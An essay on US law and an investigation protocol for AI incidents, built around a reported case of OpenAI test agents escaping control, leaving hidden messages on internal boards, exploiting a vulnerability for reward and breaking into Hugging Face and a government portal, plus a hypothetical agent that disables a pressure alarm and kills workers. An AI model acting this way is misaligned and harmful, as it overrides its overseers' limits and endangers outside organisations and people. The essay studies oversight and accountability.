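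Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a federal board to investigate AI-driven hacks. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the board would have five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, "without assigning legal fault or liability".

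The bill would therefore separate the board's work from enforcement, as Annex 13 does for air accidents. This does not settle whether the safety investigation or the criminal inquiry goes first, and Johnson reports no rule on that. The limit to federal systems and critical infrastructure could also exclude important cases. Hugging Face, for example, might not qualify.

The bipartisan November bill would create a cyber and AI review board too. It also includes safeguards for AI agents used by federal agencies and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies, according to DiMolfetta. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill on tracking AI incidents, without cosponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). Congress could add a priority clause to either board bill in a few sentences, since the NTSB's rule is not much longer.

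None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred that bill to two committees on 23 July. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

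The parties also disagree about whether new laws are needed. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they wanted new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that subcommittee members thought existing law might be enough.

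### Whether an agent's break-in is anyone's crime

People usually have in mind the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A criminal who used an agent to break into Hugging Face could be charged under it, just like one who broke in directly. The law is harder to apply in this case because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

A charge under the act generally requires that the defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department policy, under which prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, "at the time of the defendant's conduct", the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department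 cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the criminal intent that prosecutors lack. An employee can intend to break in, and the law can often hold the employer responsible. American law does not yet treat an AI agent's goals as criminal intent that can be attributed to a company.

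The privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks companies are losing this defence. The first developer whose agents broke into another organisation could say it had not known they could do that. Kajunju argues that after several such incidents, a developer that runs the same kind of test knows what may happen.

Someone who knows that a break-in may happen is usually reckless, and the act requires more than that. The act punishes some reckless damage, but only when the defendant meant to enter the computer. Kajunju's argument becomes stronger as the odds rise. If one test in a thousand ends in a break-in, the people who run another are taking a risk. But if nine in ten do, a jury might reasonably conclude that the people who started the next one knew what would happen, though a court would still have to accept that starting it with that knowledge counts as intentional access.

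For the Hugging Face breach, this reasoning favours OpenAI. There is no public evidence that its staff knew, at the time, of an attack on an outside organisation. Agents had entered an Australian government statistics portal in June, but Johnson reports that OpenAI learned of this only in August. OpenAI or any other developer would find it much harder to claim ignorance after a similar breach today.

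Bailey doubted that changing the act would help much, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Others Johnson interviewed preferred civil remedies, such as having the Federal Trade Commission treat an agent's hack as an unfair or deceptive practice.

Prosecutors can also bring charges that do not require anyone to have meant to break in, such as lying to federal investigators or destroying records to obstruct them. If an AI system killed someone, state prosecutors could consider manslaughter or negligent homicide, for which serious carelessness can be enough. The safety driver in the Tempe crash was charged with negligent homicide without any suggestion of intent. The intent requirement in the hacking law therefore protects engineers best when an agent has harmed only computers.

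It protects them less from investigation, because the FBI would have to read staff messages and question the people who let the tests resume before it could tell whether anyone knew a break-in was coming.

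## An order of investigation for AI incidents

Safety investigators and prosecutors can each have a perfect copy of an AI system's logs, so they need not compete for them. They can still hinder each other's work with witnesses, and both can lose evidence if the developer deletes, alters or withholds it. The rules for investigating transport accidents therefore need some changes to suit AI.

### How AI evidence differs from wreckage

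A developer can make any number of copies of a log or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whereas investigators of an aircraft crash may have only one jammed valve to dismantle. Anyone can check a copy with a hash, a short string of characters that is computed from the whole file and changes if even one character in the file changes. If safety investigators and the FBI both record the hash on the day of copying, either can show years later that its copy is unaltered.

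Extra copies do carry risks. Someone who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without its developer's safeguards, and the logs of an attack may contain usable techniques and other people's passwords.

A bigger difficulty is that the developer holds the originals and has to keep its systems running. If a company deletes certain logs after 30 days, a subpoena that arrives 40 days after an incident is too late to obtain that day's logs. Repairs can also destroy evidence. On 6 July 2026 OpenAI replaced an internal service that its agents had been abusing, and METR reports that this erased the messages the agents had left for each other on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the message board as wiped and then rebuilt. OpenAI says it kept the storage of the service it took offline, so some messages may survive, but METR saw only one transcript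 from before the replacement.

Some of the evidence predates the incident or belongs to other companies. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) notes that an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, about a month before the period METR could examine. OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour by accident. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes an agent that received a reward after exploiting a vulnerability to copy an answer. To explain the break-in fully, an investigator would need training records as well as logs of the attack. Agents had also shared files through outside services, and OpenAI's records might not cover this.

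An exact copy of a record keeps any gaps and errors in the original. The transcripts METR read did not include the time of each action, and most were missing small pieces, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped them. A hash taken on 20 July, when OpenAI copied the main message board, could show whether anyone changed the copy afterwards, but not whether an agent had edited the board on 19 July.

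METR could not run the model behind most of the attack again to test it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, search its training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes.

Even if investigators have the model, they might not be able to reproduce the event. A model's output depends partly on chance, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, of which about 1,200 found the main message board. If one such test in 200 ends in a break-in, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.995²⁰) that 20 repeat tests will all pass without one, so that result would prove very little. Investigators would need about 600 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least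 one break-in, and each test could require launching thousands of agents in a closed copy of the original environment.

Lawyers may also withhold some evidence from both investigations. American legal privilege generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot make its server logs secret by emailing them to a law firm. It is less clear whether privilege covers internal reviews, including any drafts by the outside advisers who validated the key findings of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An investigator with the logs and the right to question staff could redo most of that work, but it would take time.

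### What three proposals leave open

Arnold and Llerena, who had already criticised the reporting laws, called for a federal investigating body in their September 2026 Guardian article, *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*. The body would be modelled on the NTSB, with its own experts and the power to compel documents and testimony, and it could bring in outside groups such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their safeguards for developers: clear triggers for opening an investigation, a scope limited to the incident, and legal protection for some confidential information. They also suggest limiting investigations to one agency, "with priority to avoid duplicative investigations".

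That wording leaves unclear whether the FBI would have to wait. The agency might have priority only over regulators, or over criminal investigators too, as the NTSB does. It is also unclear who would lead if the agency found signs of a crime, and whether the states would have to defer to it.

An earlier paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. It also recommended legally requiring developers to build systems that support investigations, perhaps with an equivalent of a flight recorder to save a "snapshot" of the model's technical data. Such a recorder could have spared METR the work of reconstructing when each agent acted.

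It could also give a prosecutor a ready-made record of what a company's staff had seen. Dixon and Frase discuss objections about trade secrets and security, but their recommendations for the agency and the recorder do not cover access for prosecutors. They also want the agency to hold developers accountable, which an engineer might take to mean that it assigns blame.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out the most detailed timetable. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which would coordinate containment and could then examine the logs, the documents and the model.

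Ortega describes a hypothetical attack in which a criminal uses an AI model to send deceptive emails to an electricity grid's employees. The agency gives law enforcement the attacker's details during the initial response, then starts investigating the root cause 20 days after the first report. The two investigations are easy to coordinate because the suspect has no ties to the developer. Ortega does not explain what would happen if the suspect worked for the developer, whose staff the agency would need as witnesses.

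Under this proposal, the same agency could also order developers to change their safety procedures, so engineers would be explaining their mistakes to their employer's regulator. The NTSB avoids this problem because it has no regulatory power. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

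Congress could hold its own investigation. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) wants Congress to obtain all the relevant incident reports and technical findings. Congress could obtain these without much harm to a prosecution. Questioning engineers on television under immunity could undermine one, as happened when the case against Oliver North collapsed because of his immunized testimony to Congress.

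### Three orders compared

| | Who gets the data first | Who questions engineers first | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety first, with a defined switch** | Safety investigators | Safety investigators | Nobody notices a crime until the suspect has destroyed evidence |
| **Criminal inquiry first** | Police or the FBI | Police or the FBI | Engineers stay silent while other developers run the same risky test |
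| **Parallel work on shared copies** | Both at once | Either | Engineers who fear prosecution refuse to talk to anyone |

Parallel work is clearly best for data, because safety and criminal investigators can both read the same log without either losing anything. Each can also catch the other's mistakes. After the Tempe crash, for example, the police obtained streaming records that contradicted what the safety driver had told the NTSB.

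The two inquiries can share copies of records, but the order in which they question witnesses matters. Once engineers know that the FBI is looking for a defendant, many will take a lawyer's advice and say nothing, as happened after the Bellingham pipeline explosion. Safety investigators should therefore normally question engineers first, after prosecutors have had a short time to record what they already know.

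Putting the criminal inquiry first makes most sense while nobody knows who the attacker is. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. In the first days, an escaped agent can look just like a criminal gang, and a gang may strike again. Many AI incidents will probably start with the police for this reason, so safety investigators need a way to take over once the attacker turns out to be a model that someone was testing. The American transport rule has no procedure for that handover.

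Some critics would object to any investigation that avoids blame. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, attributes the breach to the company's "lack of responsibility" and neglect of basic engineering. She thinks talk of machines with their own intentions helps OpenAI escape responsibility. Branch also stresses that OpenAI chose the test conditions and chose not to enable safeguards.

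An account of the agents' motives would miss much of the cause. Safety investigators can also examine management decisions, as the NTSB did at Uber and Boeing, while leaving punishment to others. Prosecutors who have their own copy of the evidence don't need the safety report to assign blame.

### One possible protocol: the first day

Nobody seems to have published a step-by-step order of investigation for AI incidents. The protocol below is original and adapts the transport rules to the kind of evidence the Hugging Face breach left. No agency has tried it, and its time limits are judgements rather than research findings. It assumes Congress has created a federal board with powers like the NTSB's.

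The developer telephones the board's duty officer within an hour of discovering that a model has escaped its control, whether or not the model has harmed anyone. The law should define loss of control by something staff can observe, such as a model gaining administrator access that nobody gave it.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, support an early trigger of this kind. They tested eight escalation criteria on ten cases and found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require escalation only after harm is confirmed. A developer often cannot see harm that happens outside its own systems. They would escalate immediately if a developer lost control of a model, if someone stole its weights, or if it helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

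Waiting for confirmed harm instead would spare the board many minor cases but risk losing the evidence. OpenAI reportedly told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and no board could fully investigate every case. Most calls could end with an order to preserve evidence. The board could then investigate incidents with the same root cause together, as Gomez and colleagues suggest.

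A telephone call is safer than a written notice, which may go unread. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026 and that, according to the prime minister, the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it emailed a general government inbox. Ortega also suggests a telephone line staffed day and night.

The duty officer issues a preservation order during the call and confirms it in writing. It covers logs, transcripts, weights, test settings, training records, monitoring alerts and staff messages from well before the incident onward. A similar order goes to any outside company whose systems the agents used. The developer may act immediately to contain the danger, but it must copy affected machines before wiping them unless the delay would let the harm continue. It must also record anything it could not save.

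It would be better still if the law imposed this duty as soon as the developer discovered the problem, and the order only added detail. Congress could instead make the duty depend entirely on an order, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, or leave preservation voluntary. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from three federal agencies that cover preparation, response and reporting. Careful companies may follow them, but a manager with something to hide can ignore them.

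By the end of the first day, the board makes two copies of the records and publishes only their hashes. It works on one copy and deposits the other with a court. Prosecutors may open the court's copy when they have a warrant or subpoena that covers it. This is slower than giving prosecutors a copy directly, but direct access would give engineers good reason to see the board as an arm of the FBI. It would also let prosecutors read private staff messages without first satisfying a judge.

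Weights need stricter custody. The board keeps an encrypted copy in a secure facility, and opening it requires keys from both the board and the developer. Leaving the weights with the developer would reduce the risk of theft, but the board would then need the developer's permission to run the model.

If the developer claims privilege over a document, a lawyer independent of both sides decides within two weeks whether investigators may read it, subject to an appeal to a judge. A simpler alternative is to accept the developer's list of privileged documents, as Alabama's subpoena does at first, and challenge suspicious claims in court. That could keep an important internal review from investigators for months.

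### Sealed evidence and immune witnesses

Prosecutors then have 72 hours to record what they already know and to interview anyone willing to talk. They file dated recordings and notes with the court, in case they later have to show that their evidence did not come from a compelled statement.

The hashed copy can prove that a message existed before an engineer's interview, but not that prosecutors would have noticed it. METR's copy of the main message board had about 1.2 million relevant entries. Prosecutors should therefore lodge their searches and the results as well. If both investigations use AI systems to read the logs, each needs its own, because a shared system might draw on an immunized interview from the safety investigation when working for prosecutors.

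If other people or systems are in danger, the board starts interviewing immediately and prosecutors lose their 72-hour head start. A country that cared more about convictions could give prosecutors two weeks. But engineers would spend that time talking to lawyers, and other developers might repeat the mistake in the meantime.

From the fourth day, the board can compel individuals to answer questions. It keeps their names confidential and requires that their lawyers not also represent the company. Witnesses get the same immunity as under Australia's transport law. This immunity covers their answers and any evidence found through them, and it also applies in civil cases, such as the states' actions against OpenAI.

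The board could ask for voluntary interviews first and use immunity only when someone refuses, since every immunized answer makes a later prosecution harder. The OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR were forthcoming without immunity. Voluntary interviews suit incidents in which nobody expects charges, but they work less well for someone who may fear charges, such as the person who was on call and dismissed an alert.

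Immunity could also shield executives, who might hurry to confess to the board if they expected charges. To prevent this, the board should decide whom to compel and accept no requests for immunity. It should interview engineers first, and senior managers only after prosecutors have sealed the evidence against those managers. Immunity does not cover the company, or emails and other documents that existed before the interview.

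Congress could exclude executives from immunity altogether, but executives could then refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment, and the board would have to learn about their decisions from documents and subordinates. That may be acceptable when the documents are good, so prosecutors and the board should discuss each senior witness before the interview.

Aviation's experience may not apply to a handful of large AI companies. Pilots and controllers belong to big professions with their own associations, and their voluntary reports reveal thousands of small mistakes. At an AI developer, only a few people understand a particular test, so colleagues could easily identify an engineer who reported anonymously. The company also has a large legal department and competitors who would like to read its reports. The fall in reporting after the Schiphol prosecution is therefore weak evidence of how an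 AI company would react to charges.

For this reason the protocol relies on compulsory notice from companies rather than their goodwill. It still protects individual engineers, because they can fear prosecution even in a small profession. The small number of companies also helps, because the board could agree with each one in advance on where its logs are and how to copy them.

Finding independent staff would be harder. In 2024 The Washington Times described the same difficulty for the Cyber Safety Review Board, because experts move between government and private companies and the government is a client of the leading firms. Under the bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce and the heads of two federal agencies would help choose the members of an AI Risk Board, but being appointed by officials doesn't remove a member's ties to a former employer. The board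 should at least publish those ties and keep anyone who recently worked for a developer out of any investigation of that developer.

### When the lead changes

The board leads unless the Attorney General, after consulting its chair, finds reasonable grounds to believe that a person deliberately caused the harm or deliberately released the system. The AI agents' own apparent intentions don't count. If the Attorney General makes this finding, the FBI leads for 60 days, after which the lead returns to the board unless the Attorney General renews the decision in writing. The board keeps its copies and may continue working throughout.

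While the source of an attack is unknown, the FBI leads the search for the attacker. Once investigators trace the attack to a developer's test and find no sign that anyone intended it, the board takes the lead.

If someone appears to have deliberately destroyed evidence, the police take over only that part of the case. Recklessness and negligence do not change who leads the investigation. Johnson found that lawyers doubt the main federal hacking law covers a company whose AI agents broke into a system without instructions. If suspicion of carelessness were enough to put the FBI in charge, it would lead many investigations that could not end in a hacking charge.

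Congress could give the decision to a judge, who would be more independent than the Attorney General but slower. Congress could also set a lower threshold, such as suspected gross negligence, for fatal incidents. That has some appeal, because manslaughter does not require intent to kill. But prosecutors in such cases already have access to the sealed copy of the data, so they can investigate without taking the lead.

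The board's priority would not bind state attorneys general unless Congress said so, and existing bills might not change that much. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the FRONTIER Act, explains that the bill would override state laws on AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but not laws of general application. Alabama bases its subpoena on consumer protection law, which the bill would probably not override.

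Under the protocol, federal law would stop states from questioning the developer's staff for the first 60 days, but states could demand documents from the start. A state that promised confidentiality could have a copy of the technical records. Many states would resist even a short delay, especially after a death. Congress could instead let both sides investigate at the same time, as it did for road accidents in 2024, or the board could negotiate agreements in advance with willing states. Fifteen attorneys general have already coordinated on a joint letter to OpenAI. But an agreement would not bind a state that refused to sign, and a single unexpected interview could make engineers wary.

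### Publishing the report

The board sends urgent technical warnings to other developers at once. It publishes a preliminary account within 30 days and a final report within a year, without waiting for a trial. The preliminary account should keep to established facts, because early explanations often change. In July 2026 OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but METR later found that most of the agents were trying to understand the scoring system. OpenAI also first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and later traced it to models that used "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

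The developer may comment on a draft, but the board decides what to remove. The board leaves out working attack methods, passwords and witnesses' names, and says what kinds of material it has withheld. If the developer claims that a passage would reveal a trade secret, a judge can settle the dispute quickly.

Prosecutors may worry that the report will influence a jury. If the warnings have already gone out, the board could reasonably hold back its analysis of individual decisions for up to six months while prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone. An open-ended delay would not be reasonable, because other companies would have to keep guessing why the safeguards failed. In either case, criminal courts should not treat the board's conclusions as evidence of guilt.

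### The protocol applied to Hugging Face

Under this protocol, the investigation would have started before the break-in, because OpenAI would have had to call the board on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken control of an internal service.

The preservation order would have arrived the day before OpenAI replaced the service, in time to copy the agents' first message board. It would also have covered the staff messages about the alert of 27 June. The investigation board could not have stopped OpenAI from resuming its tests on 7 July, because the protocol gives it no power over the company's operations. The break-in might still have happened.

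When Hugging Face reported an unknown intruder, the FBI would have led the search. The board would already have had records of OpenAI's agents abusing a service that gave them access to the internet. If someone had thought to connect the two cases and compare those records with Hugging Face's, the board might have identified the source before 20 July.

Once OpenAI recognised its own agents, the board would have taken the lead. No public evidence showed that anyone at the company had wanted the attack. The damage Hugging Face disclosed was also limited, consisting of "several credentials" and some internal datasets, according to Scientific American. Prosecutors would have had until 23 July to seal their evidence, and compelled interviews could have begun the next day, five days before METR's researchers arrived.

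The board could also have asked questions that METR could not, about events going back to the first message boards in May and about the decision to restart the tests. Branch particularly wants to know what happened between the end of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery of it, and the board could have asked the staff on duty that week. With a preserved copy of the main model, it could also have tried to reproduce the behaviour.

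If the 30 days ran from OpenAI's discovery, a preliminary account would have been due by 19 August, a week before OpenAI and METR published theirs. By then the attorneys general would have had copies of the technical records instead of relying on OpenAI's blog posts.

All of this depends on OpenAI making the call on 5 July. Its staff were treating the problem as an ordinary security matter, and a vague definition of "loss of control" would have let them continue. A rule based on unauthorised administrator access would have been much harder to misread.

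### A manager who deletes logs

Suppose a developer called Larkfield sells an AI agent that runs pumps for water companies. At 2 a.m. the agent turns off a pressure alarm that keeps interrupting its work. A pipe bursts and kills two maintenance workers. Larkfield's on-call engineer calls the board at 3 a.m., and its duty officer orders the company to preserve everything. At 3.50 a.m. a manager deletes a day of logs and a chat in which the engineer had warned about the alarm.

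The board's technicians start copying at 9 a.m. and notice a gap in the numbered log entries. Hashing the remaining files cannot recover the missing entries. But the water company has its own record of the commands its pumps received, and the chat provider may have a backup. If the law had required Larkfield to send its logs to outside storage every hour, as a kind of flight recorder, the manager could not have deleted the only copy.

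The log deletion came from the manager's account, 50 minutes after the engineer's call. A gap alone might be innocent, since many systems delete old logs automatically, but the account and timing are enough for the police to take over the inquiry into the deletion. They warn the manager about the right to silence and get a warrant for the manager's phone. The board does not compel the manager to talk until prosecutors have sealed their evidence.

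The board keeps the lead on the accident itself, because nothing suggests that the manager wanted anyone to die. It now relies on outside experts instead of technical staff whom the manager supervises. The engineer describes the warning under immunity. Prosecutors should first try to recover the chat from the backup, because the confidentiality rules might still keep them from using the engineer's statement against the manager.

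The case is much harder if nobody notices the gap for nine days. On the fourth day, the board compels the manager to answer questions, and the manager admits deleting the logs. Prosecutors then have to show they would have discovered the deletion without that admission. The court's copy proves that the gap existed on the first day. If the prosecutors' own searches, lodged before the interview, had also flagged the gap, they could probably go ahead. Otherwise, the confession might protect the manager from a charge of destroying evidence. The board should therefore check every copy for gaps before it compels anyone who had the power to delete records.

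A state prosecutor might also consider negligent homicide charges. If Congress had not restricted the states, detectives could question the engineer that same morning. The engineer would probably refuse, but the board could still compel an answer, because federal immunity would also bar prosecutors from using that answer in a state criminal case.

Other water companies are running the same agent, so the board should question the engineer that morning rather than give prosecutors their usual 72-hour head start, even if the interview later makes someone harder to convict. By noon, the board should warn those companies to put their pressure alarms beyond the agent's control.
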